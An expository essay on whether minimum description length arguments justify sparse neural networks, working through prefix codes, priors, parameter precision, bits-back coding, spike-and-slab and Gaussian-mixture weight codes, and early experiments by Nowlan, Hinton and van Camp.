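# Minimum description length as a justification for sparse neural networks, and its limits

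## What sparse networks and description lengths are

The minimum description length (MDL) principle is a rule for choosing between models of data. The chosen model is the one that lets a sender transmit the model and the data together in the fewest bits. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* traces the rule to a series of papers that Jorma Rissanen began in 1978. Since 1993 researchers have also applied it to neural networks, where it seems to justify sparse networks, in which most of the weights are zero and which engineers wanted anyway. Whether it does justify them depends on what counts as a code and on which claim about sparsity the argument is meant to support.

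### Networks, weights and pruning

A neural network is a function built from simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to later units. In a network that classifies images, the last units output a probability for each possible label. Training changes the weights in many small steps to raise the probability of the correct labels for the training examples. We write w for all the weights and D for the training labels, and treat the images as known. The likelihood of w, written P(D|w), is the product of the probabilities that the network assigns to the correct label of each training example.

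In a sparse network, most weights are exactly zero or absent. Pruning sets weights to zero during or after training. Practitioners prune large language models to save memory and, with suitable hardware or software, to run them faster. The experiments in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) set up to 60 percent of weights to zero in small models from the Gemma and Llama families.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, went much further, with the different aim of making networks that people can read. They trained transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and after every training step zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The part of a sparse model needed for a simple task was roughly 16 times smaller than in a dense model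 of comparable loss. However, making a model of fixed size sparser reduced its capability. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examined single nonzero weights with a large effect on the loss. An automated procedure found a readable meaning for up to 20–30 percent of them, compared with 0–3 percent in dense models.

Sparse networks are worth wanting because they save memory and are easier to read. Neither benefit implies that they predict better, but the MDL argument gives a reason to expect that they do. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, Hinton and van Camp argued that a network does well on new cases if its weights contain much less information than the correct outputs of the training cases. The first way they listed to limit that information was to limit the number of connections.

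### Codes and Kraft's inequality

Measuring the information in weights requires a code, which assigns a string of bits, called a codeword, to every possible message. A sender and a receiver agree on the code before either sees the data. In a prefix code, no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can decode several messages sent in a row without separators. In Grünwald's example, the messages a, b and c have the codewords 0, 10 and 11. If the codewords were 0, 10 and 01 instead, the receiver could not tell whether 010 meant "a, b" or "c, a".

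Short codewords are scarce. A codeword of length L uses up a fraction 2^(−L) of all long bit strings, namely those that begin with it: 0 uses up half of them, 10 and 11 a quarter each. In a prefix code no string begins with two different codewords, so these fractions never overlap and cannot add up to more than one:

Σ 2^(−L(x)) ≤ 1, summed over all messages x.

This is Kraft's inequality. It holds for every code whose message sequences can be decoded in only one way, because some prefix code has the same codeword lengths. Conversely, any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality are the codeword lengths of some prefix code.

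The inequality relates code lengths to probabilities. Given a code with lengths L(x), the numbers 2^(−L(x)) behave like probabilities that sum to at most one. Given probabilities P(x), there is a code with lengths −log2 P(x), up to rounding, which adds at most one bit for the whole message and which the literature ignores. A probability of one half corresponds to one bit, and a probability of one in a thousand to about ten. If the probabilities sum to less than one, the code wastes some bits but still decodes. Minus the logarithm of a positive number is a code length only when the numbers for all the messages sum to at most one. For example, if three messages each have a "probability" of one half, the formula gives each a length of one bit, but only two one-bit strings exist.

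Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that at most 2^k predictors can have a description of k bits or fewer. As with any other kind of message, a code that gives some networks short descriptions must therefore give most others long ones. The sender and receiver also have to agree on the code before the data are known. Otherwise, anyone could design a code that gives the observed data the codeword 1, which would show nothing about regularity in the data.

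A code built for the wrong probabilities uses more bits on average than necessary. For example, if we encode tosses of a fair coin with a code built for a coin that lands heads three times in four, heads takes 0.415 bits and tails takes 2. The average is about 1.21 bits per toss, while a code built for a fair coin needs only 1. The extra 0.21 bits is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two distributions. In general, KL(P‖Q) is the average of log2(P(x)/Q(x)) when P generates x. It is zero when P and Q agree and positive otherwise.

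### The two-part code

In its oldest form the MDL principle uses a two-part code. The sender, who has both images and labels, trains a network and transmits the weights. Then the sender transmits the labels, coded with the probabilities that this network assigns to them. The receiver, who has only the images, runs the network and decodes. The total is

L(w) + L(D|w),

and the principle says to choose the w that makes it smallest. As Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, describe the trade, weights that take more bits to send must save at least as many on the data.

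The second term leaves little choice, because a network already assigns probabilities to labels, so L(D|w) = −log2 P(D|w). Blier and Ollivier point out in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* that this is exactly the cross-entropy loss that classifiers are ordinarily trained to minimise. The first term is harder to settle, because the same network can be very long under one code for weights and short under another. Grünwald warns that the procedure is therefore "in danger of becoming arbitrary". Weights are also real numbers, which have no finite code until someone decides how precisely to send them.

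Blier and Ollivier illustrate the scale with CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. Sending its labels without a model takes 166,000 bits. For a network with a million weights, each in the usual 32-bit format, the weights alone take 32 million bits, roughly 200 times as much. Large networks can count as good descriptions of such data only if their weights can be encoded in far fewer bits.

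### Priors, posteriors and variational inference

Choosing a code for the weights amounts to choosing a probability distribution over them. In Bayesian statistics, that distribution is the prior, P(w), which is fixed before the data arrive. Encoding the weights takes L(w) = −log2 P(w) bits, and encoding the data given the weights takes −log2 P(D|w) bits, where P(D|w) is the likelihood. The two-part total is therefore −log2 [P(w) P(D|w)], so the shortest description uses the weights that maximize the prior times the likelihood.

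Bayesian inference keeps the whole distribution instead of one best setting. It reweights the prior by the likelihood and divides by the total:

P(w|D) = P(w) P(D|w) / Z.

The result is the posterior. Z, also known as the evidence, is the sum (for continuous weights, the integral) of P(w) P(D|w) over all w. Dividing by Z, called normalisation, makes the posterior's total mass equal to one. A distribution with total mass one is proper. An improper one, such as a density that is constant over the whole number line, has infinite mass and cannot be rescaled to have mass one. Statisticians do use improper priors, because the posterior is sometimes still proper. For example, if the prior is flat over the unknown mean of a Gaussian with known spread, a single observation gives a proper, bell-shaped posterior. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018), in *Variational Bayesian dropout*, mention a similar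 case in which mean and variance are both unknown. The posterior is proper only if Z is finite, which one has to check for each combination of prior and likelihood.

For a neural network Z is an integral over as many dimensions as there are weights, and nobody can compute it. Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, describe a common way round this. One picks a family of simple distributions, for networks usually an independent Gaussian for each weight, and searches it for the member q with the smallest KL divergence to the posterior. That divergence involves the unknown Z, but an identity removes the difficulty:

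log2 Z = KL(q‖posterior) + { E_q[log2 P(D|w)] − KL(q‖prior) }.

Here E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. The left side does not depend on q, so raising the part in braces, the evidence lower bound, lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The q that maximizes the bound is the variational posterior. The negative of the bound is the expected number of bits for the data plus the KL divergence from the prior. Most work on noisy weights uses this sum, the variational code length, as its description length. Interpreting it as a number of transmitted bits requires a further argument, known as bits-back. The identity assumes that Z is finite.

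### A worked example

If a network has 1,000,000 weights and 8 bits are precise enough for each, sending every weight takes 8,000,000 bits. If only 20,000 of the weights are nonzero, sending just those and their positions takes fewer bits. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) uses such a code for sparse vectors. The code gives the number of nonzero entries, then which of the possible arrangements they form, then their signs and sizes.

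The count takes about 20 bits. The number of ways to place 20,000 nonzero weights among 1,000,000 positions is the binomial coefficient C(1,000,000, 20,000), and its base-2 logarithm is about 141,400. The values take another 20,000 × 8 = 160,000 bits. The total is about 301,400 bits, less than a twenty-sixth of the dense figure. The same calculation for other levels of sparsity, leaving out the 20 bits for the count, gives:

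| Nonzero weights | Positions (bits) | Values (bits) | Total (bits) | One more nonzero weight (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11,400 | 8,000 | 19,400 | 18.0 |
| 20,000 | 141,400 | 160,000 | 301,400 | 13.6 |
| 100,000 | 469,000 | 800,000 | 1,269,000 | 11.2 |
| 500,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 8.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0 | 8,000,000 | 8,000,000 | – |

The last column is the relevant one for pruning. At 20,000 nonzero weights, adding another takes 8 bits for its value and log2(980,000/20,001), about 5.6 bits, for its position. The new weight reduces the total description length only if it shortens the code for the labels by more than 13.6 bits, which means making the correct labels, taken together, about 12,500 times more probable. Spread over 50,000 training examples, that is less than 0.0003 bits each. A weight that helps a little on many examples can therefore easily save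 enough bits, while one that helps with only a single odd example usually will not.

A sparse network can also have a shorter description than the dense one without compressing the data. If the task were CIFAR-10, the 301,400 bits for the sparse network would exceed the 166,000 bits needed to send the labels without a network. Under MDL, the sender should then leave the network out.

The saving depends on the code as well as the network. Under the plain 8-bit code, which treats zero as one of 256 equally likely values, the sparse network takes 8,000,000 bits, the same as any other network with as many weights. Codes that favour zeros also differ in how many bits they use. The proof in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) drops units with no nonzero incoming weights, then gives each remaining weight an address of log2 k bits, where k is the number of nonzero weights.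 For k = 20,000, each address takes 14.3 bits, about twice the average of 7.1 bits per position in the code above.

### Three claims about sparsity

Arguments from description length to sparsity tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that some codes give sparse networks short descriptions. The worked example establishes this, because the claim requires only a code that satisfies Kraft's inequality and assigns short codewords to networks with many zero weights.

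A stronger claim is that minimising description length produces sparse networks. Whether it does depends on the data, because setting weights to zero shortens the total description only if it saves more bits on the weights than it adds to the labels. It also depends on the code, which must use fewer bits for zeros than for other values. Under the plain 8-bit code, L(w) is the same for every network, so minimising the total is the same as ordinary training and doesn't push any weight towards zero.

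The strongest claim is that description length explains why a particular training method ends with most weights at zero. This requires that the method minimise a description length and that this minimisation drive the weights to zero. A network can have a short code even if its training meets neither condition. For example, the transformers of Gao and colleagues have short descriptions under a position code, but they are sparse because the training procedure zeroes all but the largest weights at every step. The disputed case is variational dropout, which trains a network with Gaussian noise of learned strength on its weights and removes most of the weights. Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Variational Gaussian Dropout is not Bayesian*, objected that the method's prior generally leads to an improper posterior, so neither Bayesian nor MDL arguments can explain the sparsity.

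## How a real-valued weight gets a finite code length

The worked example allowed 8 bits for each nonzero weight without justifying the figure. An exact real number has infinitely many binary digits, so the sender has to give up some precision to get a finite L(w). Codes do this in different ways, which determine whether a zero weight takes few bits to encode.

### Rounding to a grid

The simplest answer is to round. Sender and receiver agree on a grid of values a distance d apart and on a prior with density p. Each grid point w stands for all the values within d/2 of it, and its probability is the prior's mass on that interval. If d is small compared with the width of the prior, this mass is close to the area of a rectangle with height p(w) and width d. As Hinton and van Camp explain, the code length then splits into two terms:

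L(w) = −log2 p(w) − log2 d.

The first term depends on where the weight lies and the second only on the precision. Halving d adds one bit to every weight.

If the prior is a Gaussian centred on zero, the first term is a constant plus a multiple of w². Minimising the two-part code then amounts to weight decay, an older method that adds a penalty on squared weights to the training loss. Hinton and van Camp took the success of weight decay as support for this crude form of MDL.

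Rissanen (1983), in *A Universal Prior for Integers and Estimation by Minimum Description Length*, instead divides a rounded parameter by its precision to get an integer, then encodes the integer. Since there is no largest integer, the code can't simply use log2 m bits for each positive integer m. The fractions in Kraft's inequality would then be 1/m, and their sum, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit, when it must be at most one. Rissanen's code uses log2 m + log2 log2 m + log2 log2 log2 m and so on, as long as the terms are positive, plus a constant of about 1.5 bits. Roughly, the extra terms tell the receiver how many digits to expect. With these terms and the constant, the fractions sum to one.

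### How many digits are worth sending

Neither code determines d. A coarser grid saves bits on the parameter but moves it further from its best value, which lengthens the code for the data. In *Fisher Information* (1999), notes based on talks by the statistician C. S. Wallace, Allison works out this trade-off for a single parameter.

Near the best value, minus the log of the likelihood rises with the square of the distance. The Fisher information F measures how steeply: it is the second derivative of minus the natural log of the likelihood, averaged over the data sets that the model could generate. A rounding error spread evenly over an interval of width d has an average square of d²/12. On average, then, rounding lengthens the code for the data by Fd²/24 nats, where a nat, the unit that goes with natural logarithms, is about 1.44 bits. The parameter itself takes −ln d nats, apart from the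 term for its position. The sum

−ln d + Fd²/24

is smallest when d² = 12/F. At that width the lost fit is half a nat, or 0.7 bits, however large the data set is.

Suppose we want to send the bias of a coin. After one head in three tosses, the formula gives a width of 0.94, almost the whole range from 0 to 1, so the sender should use almost no bits to describe the bias. After 100 heads in 300 tosses, the width is 0.094. A hundred times as much data justifies a grid ten times finer, which takes 3.3 more bits.

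In general F grows in proportion to the number of examples n, so the best width shrinks like 1/√n and the cost of a parameter grows like (1/2) log2 n. Rissanen had obtained this result in 1978. As Roos, in *Minimum Description Length Principle*, summarises it, the total for a model with m parameters is

−log2 P(D|ŵ) + (m/2) log2 n + a remainder that stays bounded,

where ŵ is the setting with the highest likelihood. The first two terms match the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score for comparing statistical models. Rissanen later showed that no code designed to work well for every distribution in the model class can do better, except on a negligible set of those distributions.

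The MNIST training set of handwritten digits has n = 60,000 examples, so (1/2) log2 n is 7.9 bits, close to the 8 bits of the worked example. The bounded remainder can shift this figure somewhat. For example, if a fair coin is tossed 60,000 times and all biases are equally likely beforehand, the best grid width for the bias is 0.0071, so the parameter takes 7.1 bits.

This rule gives the most direct argument from description length to sparsity, because if every weight takes the same number of bits, the only way to shorten L(w) is to have fewer weights. At 7.9 bits each, about 25,000 weights take as many bits as sending all 60,000 labels without a network.

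### What Wallace and Freeman do

Wallace and Freeman (1987), in *Estimation and Inference by Compact Coding*, treat the choice of precision as part of designing the code. In the strict form of their minimum message length method, the designer decides in advance which parameter values the sender may state and which one to use for each data set, so as to minimise the expected length of the whole message.

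Makalic and Schmidt (2022), in *Introduction to Minimum Message Length Inference*, give an example with ten trials and an unknown probability of success, where all probabilities are equally likely beforehand. The best code permits four estimates. The sender states 0 if there were no successes, 0.25 for one to four, 0.70 for five to nine, and 1 for ten. The message averages 3.65 bits. The average is 5.01 bits if 0.5 is the only permitted estimate, and it is also higher than 3.65 bits if each of the eleven possible counts has its own estimate.

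Finding the best such code is infeasible for all but the simplest models, so Wallace and Freeman developed an approximation. It uses the Fisher information to set the width of the grid at each point. With several parameters F becomes a matrix, whose determinant |F| fixes the volume of each grid cell, and the code length is

−log2 p(w) + (1/2) log2 |F(w)| − log2 P(D|w) + a constant that depends only on the number of parameters.

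For three successes in ten trials this comes to 3.61 bits, with an estimate of 0.32 and a grid cell 0.51 wide.

The Fisher term also makes the code length independent of the weight's units. If we change units so that the weight's numerical value doubles, the prior density halves, which adds one bit, but the grid spacing doubles, which removes one. The density term alone changes with the units, so it is not a code length.

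Rissanen's school and Wallace's arrive at nearly the same formula. According to *Refinements of MDL and MML Coding* (1999), they disagree about whether the density p is a real Bayesian prior and whether to minimise the expected or the worst-case message length. In either case, p must be a density that can support a code. In *Asymptotic Theory and First-Order Bias of the Wallace-Freeman Estimator*, Makalic and Schmidt (2026) derive the formula from the strict form, explicitly assuming that the prior integrates to one over a bounded region. They also assume that the Fisher matrix is positive definite, meaning that every direction in parameter space affects the predictions.

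### Directions that do not matter

Neural networks violate the second assumption. If a unit has 100 incoming weights and its only outgoing weight is zero, the incoming weights can take any values without changing a prediction. At 7.9 bits each, the sender would still use 790 bits to encode them. Swapping two units in the same layer, along with their weights, also doesn't change the network's function.

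Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend the two-part code to such models. They give a predictor a shorter codeword when a larger volume of parameter settings makes nearly the same predictions. Near a good setting, the volume of parameters whose loss is within ε of the best shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε goes to zero, where λ is the learning coefficient. The leading term in the parameters' code length is then λ log2 n instead of (m/2) log2 n. The two are equal if every direction in parameter space matters, and otherwise λ is less than m/2. For example, with two parameters, λ is 1 if both matter in the ordinary way and 1/2 if one of them has no effect.

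They tested the idea on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. For checkpoints saved during training, they looked for the coarsest grid that raised the loss by no more than 0.5. Over much of training, the number of grid values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ, with an R² of 0.98 for the models they highlight. The true λ of a large transformer is unknown, so the result supports the estimate as a measure of compressibility but doesn't confirm its absolute value.

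Under this code, a network has a short description if many directions in weight space do not matter, even if the weights along those directions are not zero. The argument for sparsity from the number of parameters therefore no longer holds, because it relied on the assumption that removing weights was the only way to save bits.

### Sending a noisy weight

Hinton and van Camp, working from an engineering perspective, similarly called using the same fine grid for every weight "a terrible waste of bits", because a network often tolerates large errors in some of its weights. They proposed that training should find a distribution q for each weight, such as a Gaussian with its own mean and standard deviation, and the sender should transmit a random draw from it.

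The bits-back argument shows that this doesn't require a longer code, even though the draw is itself a real number and needs a fine grid. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the scheme to a 1990 paper by Wallace. For a single weight, it works as follows.

1. Before training, sender and receiver agree on the prior p, a very fine grid of width d, and a learning algorithm.
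2. The sender runs the algorithm on the training data and obtains q.
3. The sender takes a string of random bits and uses it to pick a grid value w with probability q(w)d. On average, this uses up −log2 q(w) − log2 d of the random bits.
4. The sender transmits w with the code built from the prior, which takes −log2 p(w) − log2 d bits.
5. The sender transmits the labels, coded with the probabilities that the network assigns to them when its weight is w.
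6. The receiver decodes w and then the labels. The receiver now has all the training data, runs the same algorithm, and obtains the same q.
7. From q and w the receiver works out which random bits the sender used in step 3.

The "random" bits can be a second message that the sender wanted to transmit anyway, such as a compressed file. The receiver has now received that message too, so its length does not count towards the description of the network. Subtracting it leaves

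[−log2 p(w) − log2 d] − [−log2 q(w) − log2 d] = log2 [q(w)/p(w)].

The grid width has cancelled. Averaged over draws from q, the net cost is KL(q‖p), the second term of the variational code length.

Suppose p and q are Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviations 1 and 0.1, respectively, and the grid spacing is 2^(−20), about a millionth. If the sender draws 0.05 from q, transmitting it takes 21.3 bits, and the receiver recovers 18.2 bits of the second message, for a net length of 3.1 bits. On a grid a thousand times finer, the first two figures would rise by 10 bits each and the net length would stay the same. The net length averages 2.6 bits over all draws from q.

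Adding the expected number of bits needed to encode the labels gives the full variational code length. Honkela and Valpola point out that the identity behind the evidence lower bound then describes the length of the transmitted message, which a q that differs from the true posterior increases by exactly KL(q‖posterior).

### Precision and curvature

The noise level that minimises this code length again depends on curvature. Suppose the prior is a standard Gaussian and the loss around a weight's mean rises as in the rounding example, with curvature F. Noise with standard deviation s adds Fs²/2 nats to the expected code length of the labels, while lowering s lengthens the code for the weight. The total is shortest when s² = 1/(F + 1).

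If the labels do not depend on the weight, F is zero, s equals the prior's standard deviation of 1, and a weight with mean 0 takes 0 bits to encode. If F is 60,000, as it might be with 60,000 examples, s is 0.004 and the same weight takes 7.2 bits. The noisy code length is therefore close to Rissanen's for a weight that the data determine precisely, and much shorter for a weight that they leave uncertain.

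Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, in *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima*, measure the permissible imprecision directly. They first fix a tolerable training error. Around any setting of the weights that meets it, they place a box whose edges run parallel to the weight axes and within which the error stays tolerable. If Δ_i is half the length of the box along weight i, they count

B = Σ −log Δ_i

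as the number of bits needed to describe the weights. A large box is a flat minimum: the weights can move a good way without harm, so a few digits of each are enough. Their algorithm minimises the training error plus a multiple of an approximation to B. Under this approximation a weight gets a wide interval if the outputs respond weakly to it, and each weight's imprecision disturbs the outputs by the same amount. Because the algorithm adjusts the multiplier during training, the sum that it minimises is not itself a description length.

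In one experiment, networks learned from 200 noisy points to decide whether a point's x-coordinate was positive. Ordinary training gave a test error rate 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that of the best possible rule, while flat minimum search was at most 0.25 points above it. Flat minimum search left one hidden unit in use and set the weight from the irrelevant y-coordinate to zero. In another task, which needed only one of two hidden units, most of the weights to the output shrank to zero, but the algorithm switched off the spare unit with strong inhibitory weights of −30. This made the network simpler by reducing the number of units in use, although it required some weights far from zero.

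Hochreiter and Schmidhuber say an advantage of their method is that it needs no "good" prior chosen in advance, and the longer journal article *Flat Minima* (1997) repeats the point. Compared with the grid formula, B keeps the term for precision and drops −log p(w). Dropping it is legitimate if every weight is equally likely to lie anywhere in some bounded range, because that term is then the same for every setting of the weights, but without a bound B can decrease indefinitely.

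Many networks now use units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and zero otherwise. Doubling such a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's function unchanged, but it doubles the tolerable interval for each incoming weight and halves it for each outgoing one. With 100 incoming and 10 outgoing weights, B drops by 90 bits, and we can repeat the step as often as we like. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's own units had bounded outputs, which rules out this rescaling, but B is still a code length only when combined with a prior that limits where the weights can be.

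### What a Gaussian prior makes cheap

With a standard Gaussian prior, a noisy weight with mean μ and standard deviation s costs

KL(q‖p) = log2(1/s) + (s² + μ² − 1)/(2 ln 2) bits.

The next table compares this with the cost of sending an exact value on a grid of width 1/256.

| How the sender transmits the weight | Value or mean 0 (bits) | Value or mean 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value, grid of 1/256 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
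| Noisy, standard deviation 0.01 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| Noisy, standard deviation 0.1 | 2.6 | 5.5 |
| Noisy, standard deviation 1 | 0 | 2.9 |

Moving the mean from 2 to 0 shortens the code by 2.9 bits in every row, and raising the standard deviation from 0.01 to 1 shortens it by twice as much. An exact zero takes 9.3 bits, more than a noisy weight centred on 2 with a standard deviation of 0.01. The shortest code, zero bits, is for a weight whose distribution is the same as the prior, which means that the sender has learned nothing about it from training. Such a weight is not zero, and a typical draw from it is about as large as any other weight drawn from the prior.

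A Gaussian prior also gives hardly any reason to set a small weight to exactly zero. On the grid, replacing a weight of 0.1 with zero saves less than a hundredth of a bit, which is why weight decay shrinks weights without removing them. In the noisy code, an exact zero requires s to go to zero, and the code length then grows without limit because no finite number of bits can specify a single point under a continuous density.

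One can delete a weight after training if its noise is large and its mean is small, since the network evidently works without a precise value for it. But this extra step changes the network by replacing a noisy weight, which the code could describe in few bits, with a weight of exactly zero. A description length computed for the noisy network therefore does not automatically apply to the pruned one.

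### Making zeros cheap

For zeros to have short codes, the prior has to give the single value zero a positive probability. Under a spike-and-slab prior, the weight is exactly zero with probability 1 − r (the spike), and with probability r it comes from a continuous density such as a standard Gaussian (the slab). A zero then takes −log2(1 − r) bits to encode. Any other value takes −log2 r bits more than it would under the slab alone.

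If r is 0.02, the proportion of nonzero weights in the worked example, each zero takes 0.03 bits and each nonzero weight takes 5.6 bits plus the bits for its value. Encoding the choice between spike and slab for all 980,000 zeros and 20,000 nonzero weights takes about 141,400 bits. This matches the worked example's figure for the positions of the nonzero weights, so the spike-and-slab code is essentially the same code written as a prior.

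The table below compares the code lengths of three weight values on a grid with spacing 1/256. The row for Rissanen's integer code includes one extra bit for the sign of a nonzero weight.

| Code | Exact 0 (bits) | About 0.1 (bits) | 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian | 9.3 | 9.3 | 12.2 |
| Spike-and-slab, r = 0.02 | 0.03 | 15.0 | 17.9 |
| Rissanen's integer code | 1.5 | 10.9 | 17.1 |

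Under the spike-and-slab prior, setting a weight of 0.1 to zero saves 15 bits, so the sender should do it unless the labels then take at least 15 bits more. Kraft's inequality requires other values to have longer codewords in return, and the value 2 takes 5.6 bits more than under the plain Gaussian. Rissanen's integer code wasn't designed for pruning, but it also gives zero a short codeword, because any code for all the integers can give short codewords to only a few of them.

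Hinton and van Camp used a similar prior, a mixture of several Gaussians. The sender first picks one of the Gaussians at random, transmits the choice, and then sends the noisy weight using that Gaussian as its prior. The receiver can later recover the random bits used to make the choice, so those bits are also subtracted from the code length. Suppose the mixture consists of a Gaussian at zero with standard deviation 0.1 and probability 0.98, and a standard Gaussian with probability 0.02. A noisy weight with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1 then adds about 0.02 bits to the code length, compared with 2.6 under the standard Gaussian alone.

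The narrow Gaussian shortens the code for weights near zero, while the spike shortens it for weights that are exactly zero. To benefit from the spike, q must put some probability on exactly zero. A purely Gaussian q puts none there, so under the spike-and-slab prior with r = 0.02 the weight would take 5.6 more bits to encode than under the slab alone.

### What the codes take for granted

The grid formula is accurate only when the grid spacing is small compared with the prior's width. For a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.001 on a grid of 1/256, it gives a zero weight an impossible code length of −0.6 bits. The true probability of that grid point is almost one, so its code length should be almost zero. The Rissanen and Wallace–Freeman formulas also need enough data for the likelihood to look like a smooth peak, with curvature in every direction.

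Bits-back coding requires the receiver to rerun the training and arrive at exactly the same q. The sender also needs a second message worth sending, or the recovered bits are of no use. Later work addresses whether real codes can achieve a code length equal to the KL divergence.

All of these codes also require the sender and receiver to share the prior before transmission. Hinton and van Camp relaxed this requirement by fitting the prior's mean and variance to the weights during training. They didn't count the bits needed to send these two numbers, but this omission is small when hundreds of weights share one prior. If each weight had its own fitted prior, every KL divergence could be zero, but all the information would be in the priors, which the receiver does not have.

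Finally, the prior must be normalised. The density p(w) = 1 for every real number, for example, does not give a valid code. On a grid with spacing 1/256, the formula assigns each value 8 bits, but there are only 256 strings of 8 bits, enough for one unit of the infinite number line. In the noisy code, this prior can produce negative code lengths, whereas the KL divergence from a normalised prior is never negative. A Gaussian q with standard deviation 1 would get −2.0 bits and one with standard deviation 10 would get −5.4, so the sender could apparently shorten the message as much as desired by adding noise to weights that do not matter.

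The exception is a parameter that appears in both hypotheses being compared, which is why careful statisticians can often use densities of this kind. In their 2022 introduction, Makalic and Schmidt compare the hypothesis that two groups have equal means with the hypothesis that the means differ. Both hypotheses include an overall mean and a standard deviation σ, for which they use a prior proportional to 1/σ, cut off to a suitable range. The normalising constant depends on the range, but it adds the same number of bits to both messages, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The size of the difference between the groups is a free parameter under one hypothesis and zero under the other. They give that parameter a proper prior, a Student t distribution, because its constant would appear in only one message and would not cancel. A weight that the sender may either keep or remove needs a proper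 prior for the same reason.

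## The case for sparse weights from learned weight codes

Between 1992 and 2017, several groups trained networks with proper priors, mostly single Gaussians or mixtures of Gaussians. Most also fitted the prior, and therefore the code, to the weights during training. This work makes the strongest case for sparsity from description length, because the networks were sparse and accurate, and in at least one case encoding the network and the data together took far fewer bits than encoding the data alone.

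### A prior that adapts to the weights

In *Simplifying Neural Networks by Soft Weight-Sharing*, Nowlan and Hinton (1992) replaced the single Gaussian behind weight decay with a mixture of several. They adjusted the mean, width and share of each Gaussian along with the weights. Engineers already knew that networks often predict better when certain groups of weights have to be equal. But Hinton (2013) explains in *The Origin of Variational Bayes* that, for most tasks, nobody knows in advance which weights these are. A fitted mixture lets training find the groups.

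The penalty on a weight w is minus the logarithm of its density under the mixture. During training it pulls the weight with a force of

Σ r_j (μ_j − w) / σ_j², summed over the Gaussians j,

where μ_j and σ_j are the mean and standard deviation of Gaussian j, and r_j is the probability that a weight of this size came from it. A narrow Gaussian pulls hard on the weights close to it and hardly at all on the others. As those weights gather, the Gaussian can become narrower still, which raises their density and shortens their code.

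Suppose that 900 of 1,000 weights lie close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the other 100 have a standard deviation of 1. On a grid with spacing 1/256, encoding the weights with the best single Gaussian takes about 8,390 bits. A mixture of a narrow Gaussian at zero, with share 0.9, and a broad one, with share 0.1, takes about 4,540 bits. A typical weight near zero then takes 3.6 bits, and a typical weight from the other 100 takes 13.4. The receiver also needs the two fitted widths and the fitted share, which add only 15 bits in total at (1/2) log2 1,000 bits each.

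Moving a weight from 0.1 to zero saves 9.8 bits under this mixture, compared with 0.07 under the single Gaussian, but training may not achieve this saving. The narrow Gaussian dominates only for weights smaller than about 0.04, so it exerts almost no pull on a weight of 0.1, and something else must first move the weight closer to zero.

If the narrow Gaussian keeps shrinking, it ends as a spike. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, work out this limit for N weights that take only a few distinct values. The best prior puts a spike on each value, with a share equal to the fraction p_i of weights that have it. The weights then take

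N × (−Σ p_i log2 p_i) bits,

which is N times the entropy of their values. For the million-weight network of the worked example, with its nonzero weights spread evenly over 256 values, the formula gives the same 301,400 bits as before. But zero has no special place in it. A network with 98 percent of its weights equal to 0.3 would have an equally short code. A freely fitted mixture therefore rewards repeated values, and the network becomes sparse only if zero is the value most worth repeating.

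Both outcomes occurred in Nowlan and Hinton's experiments in *Adaptive Soft Weight Tying using Gaussian Mixtures*. In one task, the network received a random ten-bit pattern and a copy shifted by one place, and had to classify the shift as left or right. After training on 100 examples, networks with a ten-Gaussian mixture were right on 97.1 percent of test cases, compared with 89.8 percent for networks with an older penalty that favours weights near zero and 67.3 percent for networks without a penalty. The fitted mixture had no significant component at zero. Nowlan and Hinton concluded that the usual assumption, that a network contains many inessential weights, did not suit this problem.

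In the other task, networks predicted the yearly number of sunspots from earlier years. Here the fitted mixture was close to one narrow and one broad Gaussian, both centred on zero. The squared error on the test years, relative to the variance of the data, was 0.072, compared with 0.086 for the older penalty.

These priors are normalised, but the objective has no term for sending the mixture's parameters. The method assumes the same precision for every weight, which Hinton names as its main problem. It makes the weights in the narrow component small but sets no weight to exactly zero.

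### Hinton and van Camp's experiment

Hinton and van Camp handled the precision of the weights by combining the fitted mixture with noisy weights. The bits-back argument reduces the description length of the noisy weights to a KL divergence. They tested the method on a task with very little data, predicting the effectiveness of peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. They used 105 molecules for training and 420 for testing. The network had four hidden units and 521 weights, about five per training case, and the prior was a mixture of five Gaussians.

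The full description length was hard to minimise from a random start. All the weights quickly became equal and negative, and the network predicted the average effectiveness for every molecule using the bias of its output unit. To avoid this, Hinton and van Camp multiplied the description length of the weights by 0.05 at first and raised the factor to 1 in steps. The trained network had a few large positive weights, a few large negative ones and many close to zero.

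Relative error here is the squared error on the test molecules divided by that of always guessing the mean. Of five runs, the one with the lowest training objective had a relative error of 0.286. The same network without noise or a penalty had a relative error of 0.967, and the best network with ordinary weight decay had 0.317. Linear regression with a penalty on squared coefficients reached 0.291, but only when the penalty was tuned on the test data. The weight code prevented overfitting, but its advantage over simpler penalties was small and shown on only one task.

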